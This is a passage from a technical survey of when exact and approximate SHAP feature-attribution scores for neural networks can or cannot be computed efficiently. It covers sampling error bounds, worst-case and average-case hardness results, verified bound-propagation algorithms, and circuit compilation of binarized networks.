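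An algorithm that compares scores can therefore compare an unknown $s(G)$ with the known scores of reference graphs. Each reference graph has $t$ isolated nodes and edges between all the others, so its score is easy to calculate. In large graphs, the scores are close to 1/24, 1/64 and 1/160 for $t=2$, 3 and 4, and each additional isolated node reduces the score by more than half as long as $t$ is small compared with the number of nodes. A few comparisons place $s(G)$ between two neighbouring reference scores, and their midpoint estimates it with a relative error below 90%. The clique argument has already ruled out an efficient estimate this accurate.

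For other models, comparing scores can be easier than computing them. If a thresholded linear classifier has nonnegative weights and the input is all ones, sorting the features by weight correctly ranks their scores under the uniform distribution, apart from ties, as it does for baseline SHAP. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether there is a natural class of Boolean classifiers for which exact scores are hard to compute but approximation or comparison is efficient. These linear classifiers nearly meet this description, but detecting ties is still hard, at least for baseline SHAP.

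### Within a fixed amount

Sampling works well when a fixed absolute error is good enough. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, estimate the score of feature $i$ without averaging over all inputs for each coalition. They draw a random order of the features and a random input, then run the model on two mixtures of the random input and the input being explained. Both mixtures take the features before $i$ in the order from the explained input and the features after $i$ from the random input. The mixtures differ only in feature $i$, which comes from the explained input in the first and from the random input in the second. The first output minus the second is one sample, and its expected value is exactly the SHAP score.

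For "x1 OR x2" and the input (1,1), the difference for x1 is 1 only if x1 comes first in the order and both random values are 0. This has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is the score from the first worked example.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the number of samples needed. If each sample lies in a range of width $r$, the average of $m$ independent samples misses its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2}$. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, solve for $m$. The probability is at most $\delta$ if

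$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the differences lie between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$m\ge\frac{4\ln 40}{2\times0.01^2}\approx73{,}778.$$

The number of features does not appear in this formula, so a model with 1,000 features needs the same number of random orders as one with 10, though the larger model takes longer to run.

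Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a figure of about 65,000 samples for 99% confidence. They assume that the average is normally distributed, but Maleki and colleagues object that this is only approximately true for a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality does not require this assumption and gives 105,967 samples.

The user can reuse the same orders to score every feature, but guaranteeing that all the scores are accurate at once requires replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/n$. For 100 features, this raises the number of orders to 165,881. That takes about 17 million runs of the model if each order starts from the random input and switches one feature at a time to its value in the input being explained. Recent methods also need on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ evaluations, according to *Adalina* (2026).

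The calculation applies to baseline and interventional SHAP for any model with bounded outputs, including neural networks. For conditional SHAP with dependent features, the user also needs to sample the missing features from their conditional distribution, which can itself be hard.

### Why sampling does not contradict the theorems

The counting proofs need far more precision than 0.01. Rounding is guaranteed to give the right number of accepted inputs only if each score is off by less than $1/(n2^{n+1})$. Sampling cannot reach this precision efficiently, because the number of samples needed for error $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

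| Largest error in one score | Random orders for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | about 7.4 million |
| $1.6\times10^{-11}$, enough to count with 30 features | about $3\times10^{22}$ |

For 30 features, brute force takes about $2\times10^{14}$ model evaluations, so recovering the count by sampling would be slower. In *Approximating power indices* (2009), Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues prove a related limit for the Banzhaf index, the voting measure in which all coalitions are equally likely. An algorithm that learns about the game only by querying coalition values needs exponentially many queries to reach an exponentially small error, even if P equals NP.

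Sampling doesn't solve the other three problems either. In the 1,000-node graph example, the score of x is tiny whether or not the original graph has a large clique. An estimate of 0 is therefore within 0.01 of the truth either way, which meets the absolute guarantee but doesn't show whether the graph has a large clique. An estimate near 0 also can't confirm that a score is exactly 0, and two nearly equal estimates don't determine which score is higher.

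An absolute guarantee turns into a relative one if the nonzero scores are never too small. This happens in some database problems where the players are records and the payoff is the answer to a yes-or-no query. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) proves that, for a fixed query that joins tables without negation, a record's value is either 0 or at least 1 divided by a polynomial in the size of the database. Polynomially many samples are therefore enough to estimate the value to within any fixed percentage. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that values can be nonzero but exponentially small when queries may contain negation. Turning the absolute guarantee into a relative one then takes exponentially many samples.

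### Ranking features with small scores

Sampling can miss large relative differences between small scores. One example is an OR of 18 single features, the feature a, and the term "b AND c". For the input where all 21 features are 1, a has a score of about $7.3\times10^{-8}$, almost three times b's score of about $2.5\times10^{-8}$. Each score is also the probability that a single sample for that feature is nonzero, so with 73,778 random orders, the chance that both estimates are exactly 0 is more than 99%.

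Bachrach and colleagues recommend trusting a ranking only where the confidence intervals do not overlap. With an error of 0.01 on each side, two estimates must be more than 0.02 apart. Methods that search only for the $k$ highest-scoring features have a similar limit. The guarantee in *SHAP@k* (2023) allows a feature outside the true top $k$ to replace one inside it if the outside feature's score is within a chosen tolerance of the $k$-th highest.

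A user can usually ignore a feature with a score of $10^{-8}$, but when there are many features, even the important ones may have small scores. If 500 features have nonnegative scores that add up to at most 1, the average score is at most 0.002, so an error of 0.01 could make it impossible to rank most of the features. Reducing the error to 0.0002 takes 2,500 times as many samples, or about 184 million random orders.

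## Do worst-case proofs tell us about the networks people train?

Worst-case proofs apply only indirectly to the networks people train. They rule out an exact polynomial-time method that works for every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. There also seems to be no theorem showing that exact SHAP scores are hard to compute for typical networks, whether their weights are random or trained.

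### What the proofs quantify over

If FP and #P differ, every polynomial-time algorithm gives wrong SHAP scores for some ReLU networks. Different algorithms can fail on different networks. Each algorithm must fail on infinitely many, because a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by storing the correct answers in a table.

A single trained network therefore has no complexity class of its own. Its average output under a fixed feature distribution is one number, and a program that prints this number runs in constant time, even if nobody knows what the number is. Brute force also takes a fixed number of steps. Under the uniform distribution, averaging the output over every input takes about a million model evaluations for 20 binary features and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a small black-and-white image. Brute force is hopeless for that image classifier, but a faster method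 may still exist.

The networks in the proofs also look different from trained ones. The logistic model $\sigma(-35+10x_1+20x_2+30x_3)$ has the weights 10, 20 and 30 because it encodes the partitioning puzzle (1,2,3). The ReLU network for a CNF formula has one hidden neuron per clause, and its connections match the clauses. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data. No theorem shows whether this process produces networks that encode a hard counting problem.

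### What a theorem about typical networks would need

Average-case hardness concerns instances drawn at random from a stated distribution, where an instance is a model with $n$ features and an input to explain. Computing the scores is hard on average at success rate $\delta$ if no polynomial-time algorithm returns the exact scores with probability at least $\delta$ for all large $n$. A theorem for $\delta=1/n$ is much stronger than one for $\delta=1-1/n$, because it also rules out algorithms that succeed with probability only $1/n$.

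This distribution over models is separate from the feature distribution that SHAP uses to fill in missing values. The model distribution is simple for networks at the start of training, because their weights are independent random numbers. For trained networks, it would have to cover the choice of training set and architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm. It would also have to define a task for every $n$. Photographs at increasing resolution are one candidate, but extra pixels do not necessarily make it harder to tell cats from dogs.

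Proving that average outputs are hard to compute on typical networks would be enough to show that SHAP scores are too. If a solver returned all $n$ scores correctly for 1% of the networks, we could use the efficiency property to get the correct average output for the same 1% with one subtraction.

Without such a theorem, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be hard or easy on typical instances. Random instances of one well-known #P-hard problem are as hard as the worst ones, while always guessing the same answer solves most random instances of another.

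### Random permanents are as hard as the worst

The permanent of a square matrix has the same terms as the determinant, but all with plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, and it is just as hard for random matrices whose entries are numbers modulo a large enough prime.

The argument, which *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) explains, hides a hard matrix among random ones. Let $A$ have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and work modulo 7. Draw a random matrix $B$, say with rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and ask a solver for the permanents of $A+B$, $A+2B$ and $A+3B$. The correct answers are 0, 3 and 5. The permanent of $A+tB$ is a polynomial of degree 2 in $t$, so these three values determine it, and its value at $t=0$ is

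$$3\cdot0-3\cdot3+5=-4\equiv3\pmod 7.$$

This is the permanent of $A$, since 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which leaves remainder 3.

Each of the three matrices is uniformly random on its own, whatever $A$ is. A solver that works on nearly all random matrices will therefore probably compute all three permanents correctly, and these give the permanent of $A$ even if $A$ was chosen to be hard. For an $n\times n$ matrix, the method uses $n+1$ random matrices.

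In *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average*, Gamarnik and Kızıldağ (2018) describe how later work strengthened this result. Lipton's original 1989 argument assumed a solver that fails on at most a fraction of order $1/n$ of the matrices. Feige and Lund reduced the required success rate to a constant, and Cai and colleagues reduced it to $1/n^k$ for any fixed $k$, using methods from error-correcting codes.

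### From permanents to networks

The permanent can be used to construct a distribution over networks for which SHAP is hard on average. Computing the permanent of a matrix of nonnegative integers is in #P. A standard reduction turns the matrix into a CNF formula whose number of satisfying assignments equals the permanent, and the clause construction turns that formula into a ReLU network. Applying both steps to random matrices gives random networks. A polynomial-time SHAP solver that worked on nearly all of these networks would compute the permanent of nearly all random matrices, and therefore of all matrices.

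Nobody would train such networks, though. *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) leaves a similar gap elsewhere in the field. It proves hardness for specially defined functions and asks whether similar results hold for more natural problems.

Lipton's argument does not apply directly to ReLU networks with random weights, because their average output is not a polynomial in the weights. Consider the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-wx)$, where $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 1/2 for both $w=2$ and $w=3$. A straight line through these values gives 1/2 at $w=0$, but the true average is 1, because the average has a kink at $w=1$. With $n$ features, each of the $2^n$ inputs can add its own kink.

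For yes-or-no questions about scores, there is also a general obstacle to extending worst-case hardness to random instances. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) notes that a reduction from worst-case to random instances of an NP-complete problem cannot fix all its queries in advance unless coNP is contained in the class NP/poly, which most complexity theorists doubt. This applies to deciding whether a feature ever affects a linear classifier's label, which is NP-complete.

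### Models with random weights

Gamarnik and Kızıldağ's own theorem comes closer to SHAP. It concerns a 1975 model of magnetism in which $n$ spins are each +1 or −1, and every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. The task is to compute the sum of $e^{-H}$ over all $2^n$ settings of the spins, where $H$ is the energy. Gamarnik and Kızıldağ study a version in which each spin also has its own random weight, and round the exponential factors to a chosen number of binary digits. If a polynomial-time algorithm computed the exact sum for even a fraction $1/n^k$ of the random instances, for some fixed $k$, then P would equal #P.

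Their theorem implies a similar result for SHAP scores, though it does not mention them. If we treat $e^{-H}$ as the output of a model whose features are the spins, the model's average output under the uniform distribution is the sum divided by $2^n$. By the efficiency property, the SHAP scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus this average, so exact scores for one input give the sum. Computing exact scores for this model is therefore hard on average as well.

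The model gives the odds of a logistic regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Exact Shapley scores for these odds can be computed in polynomial time without the pair terms, but are hard to compute for almost all models with random pair terms. This is evidence that typical instances can be hard without anyone designing them to be, although the result does not cover neural networks or approximate scores.

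Approximation can be much easier for random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They describe each layer's activity by its means, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics called cumulants, then use the weights to calculate how these statistics change from one layer to the next. This works because each neuron in a wide random layer computes a sum of many weakly related terms, which is nearly normally distributed.

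For ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues call computing the exact average "typically intractable" but do not prove it. Their accuracy guarantees cover only random weights. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random during training. The network built from a CNF formula is an extreme case of non-random weights. Its output depends on whether all the clauses hold at once, and the means and covariances of the clause neurons do not determine how often that happens.

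### Most random partitioning puzzles have a predictable answer

Number partitioning, the source of the hardness proofs for linear classifiers, behaves very differently from the permanent. Borgs, Chayes and Pittel (2001), in *Phase Transition and Finite-Size Scaling for the Integer Partitioning Problem*, draw $n$ whole numbers at random between 1 and $2^m$, so that each has about $m$ binary digits. When the total is even, as in the SHAP reduction, the probability that an equal split exists tends to 1 as $n$ grows if $m/n$ is below 1, and to 0 if it is above 1. Pittel (2022) restates the result for this case in *Perfect partitions of a random set of integers*.

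Below the threshold there are exponentially many equal splits. If the total is even, Borgs and colleagues' formula gives their number as roughly

$$1.38\cdot\frac{2^{\,n-m}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The thresholded linear classifier built from such a puzzle accepts a share of exactly $\tfrac12-|P|/2^{n+1}$ of all inputs, where $|P|$ is the number of equal splits. For 100 random numbers with an even total, typical values are:

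| Binary digits per number | Equal splits | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about $1.6\times10^{20}$ | $1/2-6\times10^{-11}$ |
| 60 | about $1.5\times10^{11}$ | $1/2-6\times10^{-20}$ |
| 200 | none | exactly 1/2 |

With 200 digits, the chance that an equal split exists is less than 1 in $10^{31}$. A program that always outputs 1/2 therefore gives the exact average label for almost every random instance, even though the problem is #P-hard in the worst case. This output determines the sum of the SHAP scores but not the individual scores. The hardness proof uses only that sum, so it provides no evidence that the scores are hard to compute for these random classifiers.

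With 30 digits, the formula typically predicts the number of splits to within about 10%, but the reduction requires the exact number. The weights here are short enough to compute it with a table of partial sums.

The problem is harder if the program has to prove its answer, because a search algorithm must exclude every candidate to certify that no equal split exists. *The Easiest Hard Problem* places the computationally hard regime where equal splits are absent, which is also where the constant guess succeeds. A claim about average-case hardness should therefore state whether the algorithm may occasionally be wrong.

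### Why the theorems still matter

The theorems show that, unless FP equals #P, no explanation library can compute exact SHAP scores for every ReLU network in polynomial time. Any polynomial-time method must therefore restrict the networks, change the value function or return approximate scores.

The theorems also do not depend on unusual assumptions. Computing exact Shapley values is hard even when the features are binary and independent, every input is equally likely, the network has one hidden layer, and every weight is −1. Limiting depth, shortening the weights and simplifying the data therefore do not make the problem easy, even in combination. A tractable class of networks needs some other restriction, such as a limit on the number of neurons per layer.

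Worst cases also matter when someone has a reason to create them. A company that wanted to frustrate an exact audit of its credit model could build a hard formula into the network. A theorem about typical networks would not protect an auditor against this.

The algorithm in *Verified SHAP* splits the set of coalitions into branches, and its running time is at most the number of branches times the time needed to process one. The hardness results imply that on some networks the number of branches grows faster than any polynomial. Only measurements can show whether trained networks are among them.

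### Hardness that comes from the data

Some hardness theorems apply to neural networks but don't depend on any property specific to them. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove two such results for conditional SHAP with dependent features, and both hold even for a model that returns the value of one feature, $X_0$.

The first result uses a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features are independent of one another once $X_0$ is known. The proof again starts from numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ with total $2c$, and chooses the probabilities so that

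$$\frac{\Pr(X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_0=0)}=e^{-m/2-mc},\qquad \frac{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=0)}=e^{mk_i}.$$

Suppose all features equal 1 in the explained input. By Bayes' rule, once the features in a coalition $S$ are known, the expected value of $X_0$ is

$$\sigma\Bigl(m\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}k_i-c-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is the output of the logistic regression model that encodes the partitioning puzzle. The model being explained is trivial, but it has the same coalition values as a model whose exact Shapley values are hard to compute.

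The score of $X_0$ then reveals whether an equal split exists. With $m=10$, it is about 0.583 for the numbers (1,2,3), which can be split equally, and about 0.501 for (1,1,4), which cannot. Deciding whether the score exceeds a threshold is therefore NP-hard. The interventional score is almost exactly 1 in both cases, because the feature's mean is tiny. (As with naive Bayes classifiers, the reduction needs the probabilities in logarithmic form.)

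The second result uses a dataset as the distribution, with every row equally likely. Take three rows:

| X0 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the input (1,1,1), the expected value of X0 is 1/3 if nothing is known, 1/2 if either X1 or X2 is known, and 1 if both are. The conditional score of X0 is therefore

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot0=\tfrac7{18},$$

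compared with an interventional score of 2/3.

The expected values depend on how many rows match each set of known features. With $n$ other features there are $2^n$ such sets, even if the dataset is small. Van den Broeck and colleagues add rows and columns to the dataset, collect the resulting scores, and solve linear equations to find how many sets match exactly one row, exactly two, and so on. From those counts they can compute the number of ways to choose rows and columns so that every entry where they meet is 1, which is a #P-hard problem. For the columns X1 and X2 above, there are 18 ways, including those with no rows or no columns.

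Both results extend to any class of models that can return the value of a single feature, including linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, so neither is specific to networks. The table separates the two sources of hardness.

| Feature distribution | One-feature model, interventional | One-feature model, conditional | ReLU networks, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | one subtraction | one subtraction | #P-hard |
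| Naive Bayes | one subtraction | NP-hard to compare with a threshold | #P-hard |
| Dataset rows | one subtraction | #P-hard | #P-hard |

An analyst who uses conditional SHAP to explain a linear model on a dataset could therefore avoid the hardness by switching to interventional SHAP, but the resulting values would measure something different. For ReLU networks, interventional SHAP is also hard to compute exactly.

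### "SHAP is #P-hard"

Marzouk and colleagues stress that whether SHAP is computationally hard depends on the variant, the model type and the distribution, but even specialist papers sometimes call it hard without naming any of them.

*Verified SHAP* defines interventional scores for neural networks with a background dataset, then states that computing a score "exactly is #P-hard" and cites Van den Broeck and colleagues. The two relevant theorems in the cited paper don't cover this setting. The one for sigmoid networks assumes independent features, and the one for datasets concerns conditional scores. Computing interventional SHAP scores exactly is still #P-hard for the class of ReLU networks, even with one background row, because interventional SHAP is then the same as baseline SHAP, which is #P-hard for these networks. *Verified SHAP* rightly adds that hardness does not determine whether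 the scores are sometimes efficient to compute in practice.

*Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) states more broadly that with different payoff functions "the Shapley value turns out to be computationally intractable". This is true of some games, such as weighted voting with weights that have many digits, but not of others, such as Deng and Papadimitriou's graph game. Hardness for a cooperative game carries over to SHAP only if a reduction shows that the models in question can produce that game.

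Arenas and colleagues similarly describe computing quantities based on the Shapley value as "in general intractable". Their theorems are more precise than this phrase, which could be read as "usually intractable". Computing SHAP scores exactly is #P-hard for DNF formulas under the uniform distribution, but takes polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable circuits with independent features.

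## When can exact scores still be computed for a neural network?

Exact SHAP scores can be computed for almost any network with up to about 25 features, because a program can go through all the coalitions. With more features, exact computation is feasible only if many coalitions can be handled at once. This may be possible if the network behaves simply around the explained input, is narrow, or was designed to allow it.

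### Enumerating the coalitions

Enumeration computes the value of every coalition and applies the Shapley formula to these values. There are about 1.05 million coalitions for 20 features and 1.07 billion for 30. In baseline SHAP, each value takes one run of the network. In interventional SHAP with 100 background inputs, each value takes 100 runs, for a total of about 105 million runs for 20 features and 107 billion for 30.

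One table of values is enough to score all the features. Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula by coalition gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,v(S)-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,v(S),$$

so each value counts positively for the features in the coalition and negatively for the others. A program that scored each feature from scratch would repeat every network run $n$ times.

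For binary features under the uniform distribution, $2^n$ network runs are enough to fill the whole table of coalition values, while the brute-force method needs $3^n$. The program runs the network once on each input and stores the output under the set of features whose values match the explained input. Then, for each feature $j$ in turn, it takes every set $S$ without $j$ and adds the entry for $S \cup \{j\}$ to the entry for $S$. For "x1 OR x2" and the input (1,1), the entries for the empty set, {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2} start at 0, 1, 1 and 1 and end at 3, 2, 2 and 1. Dividing each entry by the number of inputs it sums over (4, 2, 2 and 1) gives the coalition values 3/4, 1, 1 and 1. For 30 features, the summing step takes about 16 billion additions.

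In the experiments in *Verified SHAP*, ExactSHAP, an enumerator in the SHAP library, took 9 seconds per input for a network with 20 features, eight hidden neurons and 100 background inputs. Each additional feature doubles the work, so at the same speed 30 features would take about two and a half hours and 40 features more than three months.

### Grouping features

Images and texts have far too many feature coalitions to enumerate, so analysts often merge features into groups. A 200-word text has about $10^{60}$ coalitions of words, but only 1,024 coalitions of sentences if it has ten sentences. The scores are then exact for a game whose players are the groups, not the individual features.

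A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. In the model "x1 AND x2 AND x3", with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, each feature has a baseline score of 1/3. If x1 and x2 form one group, the group and x3 are both necessary, so each scores 1/2, whereas x1 and x2 scored 2/3 in total when separate. Grouping can also hide effects that cancel. In the model x1 − x2, the two features score 1 and −1, and a group of both scores 0. Because the scores depend on the grouping, an analyst who reports exact scores for image regions should also report how they drew the regions.

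### Bounding many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP*, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each score and tightens them until they are equal. It uses methods developed for proving safety properties of networks.

To score feature $i$, the algorithm starts with all coalitions of the other features in a single branch. It finds a lower and an upper bound on how much feature $i$ changes the output when it joins any coalition in the branch. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm picks another feature $j$ and splits the branch into the coalitions that contain $j$ and those that don't.

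The algorithm computes the bounds by bound propagation. It represents a coalition as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that keeps its value from the explained input. In a branch, some entries are fixed and the rest can be anything from 0 to 1. The simplest form of bound propagation uses these ranges to calculate the range of each neuron in the first layer, then continues layer by layer to the output. With a background dataset, the algorithm averages the resulting bounds over the background inputs.

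Each branch also needs its total Shapley weight. If the branch fixes $s$ features, of which $r$ are in the coalition, the weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the $r$ included features come before feature $i$ and the $s-r$ excluded ones come after it. The undecided features can come anywhere, so they don't appear in the formula. Multiplying each branch's bounds by its weight and summing gives bounds on the score.

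The ReLU network built earlier for "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)" shows the procedure at work. Written as one formula, its output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-c)\bigr).$$

For baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, the bounds for feature b develop as follows.

| Step | Branch | Weight | Change when b joins | Bounds on the score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
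| Start | all coalitions | 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Split on a | without a | 1/2 | exactly 1 | |
| | with a | 1/2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Split on c | with a, without c | 1/6 | exactly 0 | |
| | with a and c | 1/3 | exactly 0 | exactly 1/2 |

The second split is needed only because plain ranges lose information. Once a is in the coalition, the output equals c whether or not b is there, so b has no effect. Plain ranges give 0 to 1 for the output in both cases, and the difference of two such ranges is −1 to 1. Linear bound propagation instead uses linear functions of the inputs as bounds. It finds the same function, c, in both cases, so the difference is exactly 0 and the algorithm can stop after the first split.

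For a linear model, linear bound propagation gives the exact score without splitting. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so the algorithm can finish a branch as soon as the branch lies inside one region. In the worst case, it has to split until every branch contains a single coalition. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, so the algorithm always terminates, but it can take exponential time.

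The full version works on all features at once, using the same branches for every score. It bounds the coalition values instead of the changes. At each step, it splits the branches that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

### How far VeriSHAP gets

*Verified SHAP* compares the algorithm with ExactSHAP on fully connected ReLU networks trained on public datasets, using 100 background inputs and a limit of 600 seconds per input. The table gives median times over ten test inputs. "Within 10%" means that every score differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most 10% of the network's output.

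| Dataset | Features | Hidden neurons | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | none | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | none | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | none | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | none | 37 s | none |
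| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | none | 49 s | none |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | none | 269 s | none |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | none | 13 s | none |

ExactSHAP failed with 22 or more features because it used up the graphics processor's 48 gigabytes of memory. This limit comes more from the program than from enumeration, which can process the coalitions in batches. Scaling up the 9 seconds for German credit gives about five minutes for 25 features. VeriSHAP needed roughly that long for Auto, although the Auto network is larger. On these tabular datasets, VeriSHAP's clearest advantage is therefore the bounds it gives for 27 to 60 features, where enumeration would take from about 20 minutes to hundreds of thousands of years.

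Those bounds can still be too wide to be useful. With 60 features, a typical score may be only one or two percent of the output, and an interval of plus or minus 10% is too wide to show whether such a score is positive. In a separate test on one Sonar input, the widest interval was plus or minus 1.13% when the run reached its 400-second limit.

The algorithm found no tight bounds on three more datasets: HepatitisC with 28 features, LungCancer with 56 and Online News with 58. The LungCancer network has only two hidden layers of four neurons, so the algorithm can fail even on a small network. It can also succeed on large ones. For Mushroom networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. Nearly all of these networks classify mushrooms almost perfectly, and they probably have similar decision boundaries, so the algorithm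 needs similar splits for each. This result is encouraging for oversized networks on easy tasks, but it may not carry over to large networks on hard ones.

The running time also depends on the activation function. The Mushroom network took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 with the smooth function Swish and 670 with tanh, which has no linear pieces to exploit.

The most striking result is for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, where the features are the 64 squares of an 8 × 8 grid over a picture of a "2". VeriSHAP computed all 64 baseline scores exactly in 34 seconds. Although there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ coalitions, the network's output was constant across very many of them. The choice of reference probably helped a great deal. It was an all-zeros image, which is plain black in this dataset, and a square that is already black stays the same when the reference replaces it. Such squares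 have a score of 0 and don't need to be split. A photograph has few black squares, so one shouldn't expect the same speed there.

A user can often tell early whether a run will succeed. Across the tabular networks, the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches needed to get within 10% (0.956 between their logarithms).

### Narrow binarized networks

VeriSHAP accepts general networks but has no guarantee on its running time. For binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all 1 or −1, there is a running-time guarantee that depends on the width, the largest number of neurons in a layer.

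A binarized neuron simply counts. It is on if at least $R$ of its conditions hold, where each condition is a feature or its negation. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, give an example with three features and three hidden neurons, each of which needs two conditions:

- Neuron 1 counts "NOT x1", "NOT x2" and "x3".
- Neuron 2 counts "NOT x1", "NOT x2" and "NOT x3".
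- Neuron 3 counts "x1", "x2" and "x3".

The network accepts an input if at least two of the following hold: neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on, neuron 3 is off. Of the eight possible inputs, it accepts exactly the four with at most one feature equal to 1. For the input (0,0,0) under the uniform distribution, each feature therefore scores 1/6, a third of the difference between the output 1 and the average output 1/2.

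In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues turn such a network into a machine that reads the features in order and keeps a running count for each neuron in the first layer. For the input (1,0,1), the three counts end at 2, 1 and 2, so neurons 1 and 3 are on and the network rejects the input. Each count can stop at $R$ because further conditions make no difference, so $W$ neurons have at most $(R+1)^W$ combinations of counts. A lookup table with $2^W$ rows gives the output of all the later layers for each on-off pattern. Filling in the table takes one forward run per row.

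With a single neuron, this is the table of partial sums for linear classifiers. With several neurons, each feature value corresponds to a matrix that moves the machine from one combination of counts to the next, and multiplying the chain of matrices, called a tensor train, gives the output. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional scores for tensor trains can be computed in polynomial time, both for independent features and for a dataset. Neighbouring pairs of matrices can be multiplied at the same time, so with enough processors the running time grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of features.

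For a fixed width, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent is the width. The table shows the number of combinations for 100 features, which have about $1.3\times10^{30}$ coalitions.

| First-layer neurons | Each neuron needs up to 100 conditions | Each neuron needs up to 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 million | 216 |
| 10 | about $10^{20}$ | about 60 million |

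Marzouk and colleagues also limit $R$, for the reason shown in the second column of numbers. If both $W$ and $R$ are bounded, the exponent no longer depends on them, so the running time is a constant times a fixed power of the number of features. A developer can limit $R$ during training.

Computing exact scores is already #P-hard for binarized networks with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not help. A wide, shallow network is therefore a worse candidate for this method than a narrow, deep one.

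Narrowness limits accuracy, though. A first layer with three neurons passes on at most eight different patterns, so the network can distinguish at most eight kinds of input, however many layers follow. Binarized weights restrict the network further, because a single binarized neuron gives all its inputs weights of equal size. Such a neuron can't represent "(a AND b) OR c", where c counts for more than a or b.

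### Compiling a network into a circuit

Bertossi and León compute exact scores for binarized networks by translating the network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, for which polynomial-time SHAP algorithms exist when the features are independent. They translate the network only once and can then use the same circuit for every input. Arenas and colleagues point out that researchers have also compiled Bayesian classifiers and random forests into suitable circuits.

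The first step writes each neuron as a formula and substitutes these formulas into the next layer, until a single CNF formula over the input features describes the whole network. For the example with three neurons, the result after simplification is

$$(\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2)\wedge(\neg x_1\vee\neg x_3)\wedge(\neg x_2\vee\neg x_3).$$

The second step compiles the formula into a sentential decision diagram, which separates the cases at each branching point. Treating the diagram's decisions as OR gates and its paired conditions as AND gates gives the circuit.

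Bertossi and León tested this on census data about 20,640 groups of housing blocks in California. The network uses 13 binary features, such as whether the median income is above average, and 13 hidden neurons to predict whether house prices are above average.

| Stage | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNF formula | 2,391 clauses | 1.3 hours |
| Circuit | 18,671 nodes | 0.83 seconds |
| Scores for 100 inputs, from the circuit | 13 scores each | 4.2 minutes |
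| Scores for 100 inputs, by enumeration on the network | 13 scores each | 7.7 hours |

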